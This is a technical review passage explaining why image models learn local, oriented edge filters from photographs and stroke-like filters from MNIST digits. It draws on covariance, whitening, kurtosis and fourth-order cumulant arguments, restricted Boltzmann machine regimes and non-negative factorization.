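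Looking at every filter can rule out the crudest form of memorisation, in which each unit stores one training image. The 2006 digit model had only 196 units, so it could not have stored all 60,000 training digits this way. It could have stored 196 of them, though the pictures of its filters are some evidence against that. A model can also store an image across many units, and then no single filter would look like the image. The 2007 Boltzmann machine had spread-out weights of this kind, and its pictures are equally compatible with memorisation and with its absence.

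None of these papers compares the filters of a model that generalises with those of a model known to have memorised its training images. Olshausen and Field's scrambled photographs and van Hateren and van der Schaaf's rotated patches are controls for a different question, whether a filter reflects the content of the images. To find out whether filters reveal memorisation, one would have to train the same model in both conditions, for instance by shrinking the training set until the model memorises it, and check whether the filters look different.

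Lee and colleagues came closest to showing how different two networks with similar filters can be. They trained a second layer on top of their sparse Boltzmann machine, and another on top of an ordinary one that had also, with some effort, learned edge filters from photographs. They then showed both networks pairs of lines meeting at various angles. In the sparse model, 17% of second-layer units responded most strongly to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 2% in the ordinary one. Physiologists had found 22% among cells in the next area of the macaque visual cortex.

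## Theory: why natural images yield local, oriented filters

Models built on different assumptions all learn edge filters from photographs, so the explanation probably lies mostly in the statistics of photographs. Correlations between pairs of pixels can't explain why the filters are local, because a model that uses only those correlations learns waves that fill the whole patch. Local filters depend on statistical structure among more than two pixels, and theorists can now explain fairly precisely how. Their explanation of why the filters are oriented is much less complete.

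### Correlations give waves

With random cropping, the covariance of two pixels depends only on their relative position, and this fact alone determines what the principal components look like. The simplest case is a ring of four pixels, where pixel 4 is a neighbour of pixel 1 and there are no borders. Suppose that every pixel has variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 with each of its two neighbours, and a covariance of 0.25 with the pixel opposite:

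$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.25&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A principal component is a filter that this matrix stretches or shrinks without changing its shape. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.75, 0, −0.75, 0), so this filter is a principal component, and the factor 0.75 is the variance of its output once the filter has unit length. The full set is:

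| Filter | Shape around the ring | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | constant | 2.25 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | one cycle | 0.75 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | one cycle, moved by one pixel | 0.75 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | two cycles | 0.25 |

All four are waves that run around the whole ring. The small edge detector (1, −1, 0, 0) is not one of them, because the matrix turns it into (0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0.25), which is not a multiple of the original.

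The same thing happens on a ring of any size. Hyvärinen and colleagues multiply a covariance $c$ that depends only on distance by a wave, which with frequency $\beta$ and phase $\alpha$ gives

$$\sum_x c(x-x')\,\sin(\beta x+\alpha)=\Big[\sum_z c(z)\cos(\beta z)\Big]\sin(\beta x'+\alpha).$$

The covariance is the same in both directions, so the terms that would change the wave's phase cancel. Multiplying the wave by the covariance therefore only scales it, by a factor equal to its variance. In two dimensions, the same argument gives stripes at any angle. Real patches have borders and come in finite numbers, so their principal components are only approximately waves.

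The principal components of any collection of randomly cropped images are waves, whatever the images show, which is why Olshausen and Field found the same components in photographs and in phase-scrambled copies.

A local filter is a sum of waves with different frequencies. On the ring, the filter (1, 0, 0, 0), which responds to a single pixel, is 0.5 times the constant wave, plus 0.71 times the first one-cycle wave, plus 0.5 times the two-cycle wave. The three waves add up at pixel 1 and cancel everywhere else. Principal component analysis cannot form this sum because the three waves have different variances, and it does not mix directions with different variances. It can mix only the two one-cycle waves, which have the same variance, and rotating that pair gives one-cycle waves at different positions.

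### Whitening removes the obstacle but makes no choice

Whitening gives every wave a variance of 1, so waves of different frequencies can mix freely, which makes local filters possible. On the ring, dividing each wave's output by its standard deviation and rotating back to the original pixels gives a filter for pixel 1 of about (1.24, −0.33, 0.09, −0.33), a bright centre with dark neighbours. Hyvärinen and colleagues did the same with patches of photographs and got one such filter for each pixel, all identical except for position. These filters resemble the receptive fields of retinal cells.

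Covariances alone can therefore give local filters, but only if one chooses this particular rotation. The rescaled waves and every rotation in between whiten the data just as well. The local filters are also centre-surround, so they have no orientation.

There are too few pixel covariances to determine a full set of filters. A patch of $n$ pixels has $n(n+1)/2$ different covariances, because the covariance of pixels 1 and 2 equals that of pixels 2 and 1, but a full set of filters has $n^2$ weights. For patches of 12 by 12 pixels, there are 10,440 covariances and 20,736 weights.

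If images were Gaussian, their statistics would not determine which filters to choose. Covariances completely describe a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, and after whitening, the probability density of an image depends only on its distance from the origin. The distribution is then the same in every direction, so any preference for one filter over another would have to come from the training procedure.

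For randomly cropped images, covariances carry the same information as the average strength of each sine wave that makes up the images. They carry no information about the waves' phases, which determine how the waves line up. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the importance of phase by combining the phases of one photograph with the wave strengths of another. The result looks like the photograph that supplied the phases. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* also attributes the local structure of photographs to their phases, and concludes that pairwise correlations cannot describe it.

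### Sparse responses break the tie

Suppose that a unit's response $s_1$ is 0 nine times out of ten and $\pm\sqrt{10}$ otherwise, with both signs equally likely. The variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the fourth moment is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the excess kurtosis is 7. Now suppose that a second response $s_2$ has the same distribution and is independent of the first. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives the response $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$, which also has a variance of 1. Its fourth moment is

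$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb E\big[(s_1+s_2)^4\big]=\tfrac14\,(10+6+10)=6.5,$$

where the 6 comes from the term $6s_1^2s_2^2$. The excess kurtosis is therefore 3.5, half of what it was. Covariances cannot tell the original pair from the rotated pair, but kurtosis can. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$ the value is $7(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$, which is largest when the two responses are not mixed at all.

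An equally weighted sum of $m$ independent such responses has an excess kurtosis of $7/m$, which is 0.07 for a hundred of them. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is close to Gaussian. A wave-shaped filter that fills the patch sums contributions from many places, so its output tends towards a Gaussian. A local filter depends on only one place, where the image often varies little, so its output is often near zero.

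However, high kurtosis alone does not favour local filters. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a response as a product $s=d\,g$, where $g$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and $d$ is the local contrast, independent of $g$. Its excess kurtosis works out as

$$\text{kurt}(s)=3\big(\mathbb E[d^4]-\mathbb E[d^2]^2\big),$$

provided that $\mathbb E[d^2]=1$, and it is positive whenever the contrast varies. Say that $d^2$ is 0 half the time, as in clear sky, and 2 the other half. The excess kurtosis is then 3. If one value of $d$ applies to the whole patch, every filter gets this same kurtosis of 3, whether it is a wave or an edge detector, and nothing separates them. If the left and right halves of the patch have independent contrasts, a filter that stays within one half still gets 3, while a filter that draws equally on both halves gets 1.5. Kurtosis favours local filters because contrast varies from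 place to place within a patch.

### Where the sparseness comes from

Photographs show opaque objects that partly hide one another. The dead-leaves model is a simple mathematical version of this. Opaque shapes, each a random shade of grey, fall onto a plane until they cover it. The resulting image, viewed from above, has regions of uniform grey with sharp outlines.

Suppose that an outline passes between two neighbouring pixels one time in ten, and that the greys are spread evenly between black and white. The difference between the two pixels is then zero nine times out of ten. This difference has an excess kurtosis of 21, higher than the 7 above because the jumps also vary in size. Two pixels that are too far apart to lie on the same leaf nearly always differ, and the excess kurtosis of their difference is −0.6. A filter that compares two pixels therefore has a sparse output only if the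 pixels are close together.

The outlines may also explain why the filters are oriented. Most outlines are long compared with a small patch, so they look nearly straight within it. A round filter responds to them at any angle, whereas an elongated filter responds mainly to outlines that run along it, and so responds less often. If a response is nonzero with probability $p$ and then always has the same size, its excess kurtosis is $1/p-3$. Suppose a round filter responds one time in ten. A filter that responded to only one of eight equally common angles would respond one time in 80, which would raise the excess kurtosis from 7 to 77. The actual gain is smaller, since filters also respond to nearby angles. Lengthening the filter helps only up to a point, because real outlines bend and end.

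Measurements on photographs agree with this picture. Field (1987) compared several Gabor-like codes on six images of natural scenes. The orientation and frequency tuning of simple cells suited these images well for turning dependencies between pixels into uneven distributions of single responses. Field added that such codes would be inefficient for many other kinds of image. *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) measured the kurtosis of filter responses to 55 calibrated photographs. It was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Both studies tested ready-made filters, so they show that Gabor-like filters score well on photographs, but not that a learning algorithm would find them.

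Natural images contain objects of many sizes, so they ought to produce filters of many sizes. Daniel Ruderman showed in 1997 that images have the same statistics at every magnification if they consist of independent objects that hide one another and the sizes of the visible regions follow a power law, with many small regions, few large ones and no typical size. Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, tested whether learned filters share this scale invariance. Loxley used 256 Gabor functions as basis functions and let sparse coding adjust only their position, angle, phase, widths and frequency. Ten training runs on patches of 16 by 16 pixels gave 2,560 functions. Their sizes followed a heavy-tailed distribution with no typical value over a wide range, and larger functions had proportionally coarser stripes.

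The ratio of length to width, however, stayed close to whatever initial value Loxley chose, even though length and width each changed a great deal. The photographs apparently did not determine this ratio, at least when the basis functions had to be Gabor functions. This is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the exact proportions of a learned edge filter. Because Loxley assumed the Gabor shape, the experiment also gives no evidence about why filters are local or oriented.

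Colour has only three dimensions, so we can look at its whole distribution and see how kurtosis varies with direction after whitening, which is not possible for a patch of hundreds of pixels. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) simulated how the three types of cone cell in the eye respond to each pixel of 503 photographs, which gave more than 100 million data points. After whitening, all directions had the same variance but very different tails. The excess kurtosis was −0.6 from dark to light, 4.3 along the axis that compares short-wavelength cones with the other two types, and 27.0 along the axis that compares long-wavelength with medium-wavelength cones.

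Principal component analysis uses only covariances, which do not reveal these tails. In a sparse coding model with non-negative activities and four basis vectors, two of the vectors pointed to colours, roughly along the two heaviest tails. With six, the vectors pointed to red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. This experiment treated every pixel separately, so it does not test whether filters are local, but it does show that sparse coding can follow heavy tails that principal component analysis misses.

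### Networks that learn local filters without a sparsity penalty

Sparse coding and independent component analysis directly reward sparse or independent outputs. Local filters also appear in ordinary neural networks without such a reward, and researchers have used small artificial tasks to analyse how. These tasks are supervised, with the network learning to distinguish two classes of labelled images, so the results may not apply to the unsupervised models that learn edges and strokes.

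Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, generated images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image starts as smooth Gaussian noise $z$, and every pixel then passes through an S-shaped function:

$$x_{ij}=\frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)}$$

The constant $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. When the gain $g$ is small, $\psi$ is almost a straight line and the image stays almost Gaussian. When $g$ is large, most pixels end up near one of two values, and the image consists of light and dark blobs with sharp edges. Correlations extend about 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other, so the first class has finer blobs.

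Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network with 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, and it classified more than 98% of new images correctly. About half the units had become local, with large weights in only one small region. The others had become fine waves across the whole image. To measure locality, they used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\text{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2},$$

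which is 1 if a single weight is nonzero and 1/784, or about 0.001, if all 784 weights have the same size.

They then replaced the images of each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariances. The same network did only slightly worse at the task, but it learned no local filters. All its units were sums of waves, and the inverse participation ratio stayed near zero throughout training. Hence the local filters in the first network came from structure beyond the covariances. The filters showed this much more clearly than the small difference in accuracy did.

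To see where the local filters come from, Ingrosso and Goldt reduced the network to a single unit and expanded its learning rule. With very small steps, the weights $w$ change as

$$\dot w=\frac12\sum_{\mu}\big(c_2^\mu+c_4q^\mu\big)\,C^\mu w+\frac{c_4}{2}\sum_\mu \Delta T^\mu w^{\otimes3},$$

where $\mu$ runs over the two classes, $C^\mu$ is the covariance matrix of a class, $q^\mu$ is the variance of the unit's response to that class, and $c_2^\mu$ and $c_4$ are coefficients that depend on the labels and the unit's settings. The object $\Delta T$, the fourth-order cumulant, has one entry for every set of four pixels:

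$$\Delta T_{ijkl}=\mathbb E[x_ix_jx_kx_l]-C_{ij}C_{kl}-C_{ik}C_{jl}-C_{il}C_{jk}$$

The fourth-order cumulant measures how far the average product of four pixels deviates from the value their covariances would give if the pixels were jointly Gaussian. It is therefore zero for Gaussian images. When all four pixels are the same pixel, with variance 1, it equals that pixel's excess kurtosis.

The first term in the learning rule treats each wave separately, as multiplication by the covariance matrix did on the ring. On its own, it makes waves grow or shrink without lining up their phases, and the weights settle into a few waves. The second term couples the waves. Ingrosso and Goldt found that the single unit became more local as the gain rose, but when they dropped the second term, it did not become local at any gain. They broke the cumulant down into a sum of simple patterns, somewhat as principal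 component analysis breaks down a covariance matrix. The leading patterns were local, and their width closely tracked the width of the learned filter.

The network learns the covariances first. Early in training, its test error on the blob images was the same as that of a network trained on the Gaussian copies. The two errors diverged when the filters began to become local.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which property of the images matters in the same two-class task. They studied one unit whose output is its dot product with the image, or zero if that is negative. Early in training, its weights follow approximately

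$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_1 w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning, and $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the classes with short and long correlations. When pixels have variance 1, the argument of $\varphi$ has a simple meaning. For each pixel it is the correlation $a$, within the second class, between that pixel and the unit's response. The function $\varphi$ turns this correlation into a push on the pixel's weight, and its form depends only on how the values of a single pixel are distributed. The last term mainly keeps the weights from growing without limit.

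For Gaussian pixels, $\varphi(a)$ is exactly $0.80\,a$, so every weight gets a push proportional to its pixel's correlation, which favours no region. For pixels that are always +1 or −1, a correlation of 0.1 still gives a push of 0.08, but a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.96 instead of the Gaussian 0.72. Weights in regions where the correlation is already high therefore grow disproportionately, and the filter contracts to one spot. Lufkin and colleagues show that, roughly speaking, $\varphi$ has this amplifying shape when the pixel values have negative excess kurtosis, and the opposite shape when the excess kurtosis is positive.

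They tested this in simulations by training the unit from 30 random starting points on images with a range of pixel kurtoses. As predicted, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive. In 26 of 28 further runs with two-valued pixels, the approximate equation also predicted exactly where the filter would end up.

### Kurtosis of pixels and kurtosis of responses

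These results need not contradict the earlier argument, in which positive kurtosis led to local filters. That argument was about the kurtosis of a filter's responses, whereas Lufkin and colleagues' condition is about the kurtosis of single pixel values, and the two can have opposite signs. In a dead-leaves image with evenly spread greys, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 for pixel values, while it was 21 for the difference between neighbouring pixels in the example above.

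Even for responses, the sign of the excess kurtosis depends on the images. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, it started near zero and fell as the filters became local. This makes sense for images of two-valued blobs. A filter smaller than a blob usually covers a single shade, so its response is nearly two-valued, and a variable that is always +1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible. A filter that covers many blobs averages them, so its responses are closer to Gaussian and their excess kurtosis is close to zero. Local filters had the less Gaussian responses, as they do on photographs, but their excess kurtosis was negative instead of positive.

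Lufkin and colleagues tested several combinations of images and models:

| Images | Excess kurtosis of pixel values | Model | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-valued pixels | −2 | one unit, two classes | local |
| adjustable kurtosis | −0.93 | ten units, two classes | local |
| adjustable kurtosis | 3.28 | ten units, two classes | slow waves |
| adjustable kurtosis | 7.66 | independent component analysis | local |
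| elliptical, very heavy tails | infinite | one unit, two classes | a single wave |

Independent component analysis found local filters where the two-class rule predicts none, because it optimizes for non-Gaussian outputs, whether their kurtosis is positive or negative. So negative pixel kurtosis is a requirement of the two-class network, not of feature learning in general.

In an elliptical distribution, the surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids. One example is a Gaussian image multiplied by a random contrast that applies to the whole image, as in the case above where every filter had a kurtosis of 3. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the covariances, a single unit trained on such images settles into a wave however heavy the tails are. In tests on three elliptical distributions, a fitted wave matched the learned weights with an error of 4 to 10% of their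 size. Heavy-tailed responses are therefore not enough to make a filter local, which limits the use of response kurtosis to explain or diagnose locality.

The sign of the pixel kurtosis in photographs depends on the preprocessing. Belsten and colleagues measured an excess kurtosis of −0.6 along the dark-to-light axis, but they had compressed the pixels' brightness and whitened them only by colour. Whitening that removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels makes each pixel the output of a centre-surround filter, and Bell and Sejnowski measured a mean excess kurtosis of 4.5 for such outputs. Sparse coding learns edges from photographs whitened this way, so the mechanism in the two-class network probably doesn't produce those edges.

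### How many images does it take?

Covariances are easy to estimate from a moderate number of images, but fourth-order structure is not. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) calculated how many images an algorithm needs to find one non-Gaussian direction hidden among $d$ dimensions. Their artificial data are Gaussian in every direction except one, along which they cluster around two values. After whitening, covariances cannot be used to find that direction. They mainly studied FastICA, the most popular algorithm for independent component analysis. At each step, it updates a filter using an average over a large batch of images.

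| Method | Images needed, up to constant and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| exhaustive search with unlimited computing time | $d$ |
| best algorithms that run in reasonable time | $d^2$ |
| plain stochastic gradient descent, one image at a time | $d^3$ |
| FastICA from a random start | $d^4$ |

A rough estimate explains the last line. A random filter overlaps with the hidden direction by only about $1/\sqrt d$. The useful part of FastICA's update is proportional to the cube of this overlap, so it is about $d^{-3/2}$. The random error in an average over $n$ images is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The useful part matches the error only when $n$ is about $d^4$. Ricci and colleagues proved that with this many images, one step finds the direction almost perfectly. With only $d^2$ images, one step does no better than the random start.

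They also showed that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can reach $d^2$, but it must average its objective at each step over many filters around the current one. This works only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data, and one would not normally know in advance whether it does. Plain excess kurtosis happens to suit their artificial data.

Bell and Sejnowski got edge filters from 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, fewer than these scaling laws suggest they would need. For patches of that size, $d^2$ is about 21,000 and $d^4$ is about 430 million. Scaling laws leave out constant factors, and Bell and Sejnowski used a different algorithm, but a gap this large suggests that photographs are much easier to learn from than the artificial data.

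Ricci and colleagues tested this by running FastICA on patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With $2d$ patches, the loss on new patches barely changed. With $2d^2$ patches, it fell from the start, far earlier than the theory predicts. Asymmetry between light and dark could not explain the early drop, because the usual versions of FastICA ignore asymmetry. Giving the hidden direction heavier tails did not change the scaling in the artificial data, although it made the results fluctuate more. They also measured the ratio between the fourth moment of responses to Gabor-like filters and that of responses to random filters. This ratio was larger on photographs than in the heavy-tailed artificial data, but their estimates of it converged slowly. They tentatively concluded that the non-Gaussian structure of photographs is strong enough to make up for an inefficient algorithm.

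Small training sets can also make a sparsity objective favour memorisation. If there are no more images than pixels, and no image is a weighted sum of the others, then for each training image some filter gives 1 for that image and 0 for all the rest. With 100 images, such a filter's responses have an excess kurtosis of about 97, more than an edge detector is likely to reach. A full set of these filters has the training images themselves as basis functions. The objective therefore rewards storing the images when there are few of them, and edges become the better solution only when there are many. Because the same objective can lead to either solution, a highly sparse code is no evidence that a model has generalised.

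Ricci and colleagues also studied deep networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, including AlexNet. At regular points during training, they measured the excess kurtosis of the first layer's responses, averaged over units and patches. It stayed near zero at first, rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. Rough Gabor filters appeared in AlexNet during this rise and became sharper afterwards. Nothing in the training rewarded sparse responses. The timing fits the idea that training also moves these networks' filters toward non-Gaussian directions, though it does not show that kurtosis causes the filters to form. AlexNet is also weak evidence on locality, since its convolutional filters cover only a small window by design, although it did have to learn their orientation and frequency.

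### What the theory does not yet explain

None of these analyses derives orientation from a mathematical model of images. Lufkin and colleagues' filters are single bumps, without a preferred angle or the alternating light and dark bands of a simple cell. When they first passed the images through a centre-surround filter, the learned filters developed these bands, but they found this case hard to analyse. To get orientation, they suggest building on work by Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli, in which the level of noise affects whether filters become oriented. Ricci and colleagues' artificial data has a single hidden direction with no spatial layout, so locality and orientation have no meaning in it. They describe finding a data model that leads to filters that are both local and oriented as an open challenge. The argument from straight outlines is plausible and consistent with Field's measurements,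 but nobody has turned it into a theorem about what a given algorithm learns.

Another gap is that the equations describe one unit at a time, and the position of a single unit's filter depends on the random start. In a network, the local filters spread out to cover the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt attribute this to units repelling one another, an effect that occurs even with Gaussian images and that they could not analyse in general. They also note that fully connected networks trained to classify real images do not normally develop local filters on their own. Their blob images are thus a favourable case, and it is unclear which feature of real classification tasks prevents local filters from forming.

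Supervised results may carry over to unsupervised models in some cases. Ingrosso and Goldt cite work by Harsh and colleagues on restricted Boltzmann machines trained without labels on a row of two-valued pixels in which neighbours tend to agree. These machines also developed local filters. This setting is close to the simplest case in Lufkin and colleagues' theory but far from photographs.

Finally, the kurtosis argument assumes that an image is a sum of independent parts, which is not true of photographs. Hyvärinen and colleagues summed their learned basis functions with random activities, and the resulting patches contained edge-like pieces but did not look like patches of real photographs. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, call the independence assumption a severe limitation, since an edge in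 one place makes an aligned edge nearby more likely. They added a matrix of learned interactions between units to sparse coding and trained the model to remove noise from photographs. It removed noise far better than standard sparse coding and restored long contours from scattered fragments. Its basis functions were still local, oriented and Gabor-like, much like those of standard sparse coding. The interaction matrix stored how edges join up, so pictures of the filters do not show it.

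## Theory: why handwritten digits yield strokes

The theory for photographs relies on random cropping, which gives every position in a patch the same statistics. MNIST digits are whole and centred, so the theory does not apply to them directly. Their pixel statistics also differ from those of photographs in other ways, and each difference affects the filters.

### How digits differ from photographs

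Each MNIST digit is scaled to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and placed with its centre of mass in the middle of a 28-by-28 image, so similar strokes recur in the same places. The central pixel often has ink in a 1 or an 8 and rarely in a 0, and the curve at the top of a 2 lies close to the one at the top of a 3. A unit can therefore specialise in one curve at one place. In randomly cropped photographs, any particular curve is rare at any particular place, whereas short straight edges are common everywhere.

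The border of the image is always empty, which is enough to make part of every filter blank. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the data average that makes a weight grow is zero for a pixel that never has ink. Once the pixel's bias is low enough, the opposing model average is also practically zero, and the weight stays near its small random starting value. But empty borders explain only a small part of the filters' locality, because the 20 by 20 pixel box containing the digit covers half of the image, while the stroke filters described below cover about a tenth.

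Nearly every pixel is either ink or paper. If a pixel is ink in a fraction $q$ of images, its excess kurtosis is $1/(q(1-q))-6$, which is −2 at $q=0.5$ and turns positive below about $q=0.21$. Lufkin and colleagues found that negative pixel kurtosis leads to local filters in their two-class networks. Their theory assumes that all pixels have the same statistics, but in MNIST the kurtosis is negative for pixels in the middle of the image and not for those further out.

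Pen width is roughly constant, so a stroke has two parallel edges a few pixels apart. The position of one edge predicts the position of the other, and a single unit can represent both. This favours bars over the one-sided edge detectors often learned from photographs. The constant pen width also gives the filters a typical width, whereas the filters that Loxley fitted to photographs had no typical size.

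Finally, digits vary in far fewer than 784 directions. Lee and colleagues kept only 69 principal components and still learned stroke filters. A model therefore needs only a modest number of filters. The data do not determine the weights in directions where the digits never vary.

### About twenty strokes per digit

Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gave the most detailed account of how a restricted Boltzmann machine builds digits from strokes. They rounded the MNIST pixels to black or white and trained a machine with 400 rectified linear hidden units on all 60,000 training digits for 200 passes. The most likely value of such a unit is its input minus a threshold $\theta$, or zero if the input is below the threshold.

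After training, each filter was concentrated in a small region and looked like a piece of a stroke, with both positive and negative weights. When the machine generated a digit, about 240 of the 400 hidden units were silent. The rest ranged from weakly to very strongly active. To count the strongly active ones without choosing an arbitrary cutoff, Tubiana and Monasson used

$$\hat L=\frac{\big(\sum_j h_j^3\big)^2}{\sum_j h_j^6},$$

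where $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$. If 20 units have an activity of 10 and 140 have an activity of 1, the formula gives 20.3, so the weak units hardly count. With first and second powers instead of third and sixth, it would give 54. In the trained machine, $\hat L$ averaged about 20.

They also estimated the fraction $p$ of weights that differ clearly from zero, with the inverse participation ratio that Ingrosso and Goldt used to measure locality. This fraction fell from 1 at the start of training to about 0.1, or about 78 pixels per filter. The training did not reward sparse weights or sparse activity, so the locality of these filters is better evidence about the digits than the locality of the Ranzato filters, which a weight penalty helped to produce.

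The generated digits included many variants that were not in the training set. Tubiana and Monasson also started from each of the 70,000 MNIST images and increased its probability under the machine until they reached a local maximum. The maxima differed from the starting images by about seven pixels on average, for both training and test digits. If the machine had only stored its training digits, the maxima should have been much closer to those than to the test digits.

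### Three regimes

To find out which properties of the weights matter, Tubiana and Monasson analysed machines with random weights. Each weight is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise $+1/\sqrt N$ or $-1/\sqrt N$ with equal probability, where $N$ is the number of pixels. All hidden units have the same threshold $\theta$, and all pixels have the same bias $g$. They then calculated the lowest-energy states of very large machines with a fixed ratio $\alpha$ of hidden units to pixels, using a method from the physics of disordered magnets. They found three regimes, for which Tubiana and colleagues later gave more descriptive names:

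| Regime | Name in physics | Hidden units active for one image | What one filter holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| prototypical | ferromagnetic | one, strongly | a whole pattern |
| intricate | spin glass | nearly all, weakly | nothing recognisable alone |
| compositional | compositional | a moderate number, strongly | a part |

A machine's regime depends on the relative strength of signal and noise. If an image matches a unit's filter, the contributions of all the nonzero weights add up, and the unit's input grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$. For the other units, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the input stays small however large the image is. When the hidden units act back on the pixels, one strongly active unit contributes an amount to each connected pixel's input that does not depend on $N$. Each weakly active unit contributes only about $1/\sqrt N$, with a random sign,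 but there are $\alpha N$ of them, so their combined contribution is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$. With too many hidden units, this noise overwhelms the signal, and the machine enters the intricate regime.

A threshold solves this problem by setting the weak activities to zero. According to the calculation, a machine with a high enough threshold avoids the intricate regime with any number of hidden units per pixel. Gaussian hidden units have no threshold, and a machine with them is equivalent to the Hopfield model, a classic memory model that stores whole patterns and retrieves them one at a time. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (Cocco, Monasson and colleagues, 2017) reports that machines with Gaussian units also fit MNIST less well than machines with on-off or rectified linear units.

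Sparse weights are what allow several units to be strongly active together. If all weights are nonzero, one active unit already pushes every pixel towards ink or paper, and a second unit with random weights would contradict it at half of them. If only a tenth of the weights are nonzero, one unit leaves 90% of the pixels free, and two units overlap on only about 1% of them. Switching on more units lowers the energy until overlaps become common. The lowest energy occurs at

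$$L=\frac{\ell}{p},$$

where $L$ is the number of strongly active units and $\ell$ depends on the thresholds, the biases and $\alpha$, but not on $p$ when $p$ is small. In the machine trained on MNIST, $\ell$ is about 20 × 0.1 = 2, so an average pixel is connected to about two of the strongly active units.

The compositional regime therefore requires sparse weights, nonlinear hidden units and thresholds high enough to silence most of them. It also requires moderate pixel biases, since biases that are too small lead to the intricate regime and ones that are too large lead to the prototypical regime. The nonzero weights must be large enough for the active units to control the pixels despite the randomness of sampling. The sum of squared weights per hidden unit should be well above 1, and in machines trained on MNIST it was about 7.

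Tubiana and Monasson compared the theory with about a hundred machines trained on MNIST with different penalties on the weights, which gave different values of $p$. The number of active units followed the $1/p$ law over a tenfold range of $p$. The theory also predicted how closely a digit matches the filters of its active units, but it got only the trend right, not the values. The agreement improved when they let $p$ vary between pixels as it does in the trained machines, where border pixels have few connections and central pixels have many.

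The theory takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training leads to sparse ones. Tubiana and colleagues point out that sparse weights are sufficient for this regime but may not be necessary, and that training on data made of parts doesn't always produce them. On artificial protein sequences, their machines learned sparse weights only with a sparsity penalty. The penalty reduced accuracy slightly, which they took as a sign that the sequences are composed of parts. They say sparse weights fit much worse when data is clustered around a few prototypes. The accuracy a model loses when its weights are forced to be sparse may therefore be a better test of whether data is made of parts than how its filters look.

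### Whole patterns before strokes

During training, a machine can pass through the other regimes. Decelle and Furtlehner (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*, trained 500 hidden units on MNIST very slowly and inspected them along the way. While the weights are small, the filter $w$ of a hidden unit changes approximately as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=Cw-w,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. (This holds for pixels and units with values ±1 and without biases.) Principal components with a variance above 1 grow, and the strongest grows fastest. At first, all filters therefore resembled the leading component, and every sample the machine generated looked like a filter. Later, the filters resembled many different components but still filled the image, and the samples were still copies of single filters. Only after much longer training did the filters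 become local, and by then the samples looked like varied digits.

In this machine, local filters and varied samples appeared at about the same time. Its weights kept changing afterwards, and Decelle and Furtlehner could not say whether it was then learning more structure or overfitting. One also can't tell from the filters when to stop training.

Ranzato and colleagues saw no recognisable shapes in the weights of their Boltzmann machine in 2007, possibly because strokes appear late in training and they stopped too early. Their machine also had fewer units and was trained on only 20,000 digits, which may also have contributed.

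### Adding without cancelling

A simpler explanation for parts starts from the fact that ink can only be added to an image, not subtracted. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung popularized this idea in 1999 with *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. Their method represents each image as a weighted sum of basis functions, as sparse coding does, but allows no negative numbers in either the basis functions or the activities. Trained on 2,429 small photographs of faces, it found parts such as mouths and noses, whereas principal component analysis found patterns that covered the whole face.

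Suppose a model must represent a 3 and an 8 written in the same position, so that the 8 covers the 3. If activities can be negative, the model can store the 8 whole and produce the 3 by subtracting the strokes on the left. If activities and basis functions must all be non-negative, nothing can remove unwanted ink, so the model can use a basis function only in images that have ink everywhere the function does. It can't use a whole 8 to draw a 3, but it can use the right-hand curves to draw both digits. The more images share a basis function, the smaller the area of ink they have in common, so sharing favours small pieces.

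A model needs to share parts between digits only when it has too few units to store each digit whole. For example, if every digit consists of one of three top halves and one of three bottom halves, there are nine possible digits. Six units that each store one half can draw all nine, while six units that each store a whole digit can draw only six. With nine units, storing whole digits works just as well. Similarly, a non-negative model with as many units as training images can memorise every image and still satisfy its constraints.

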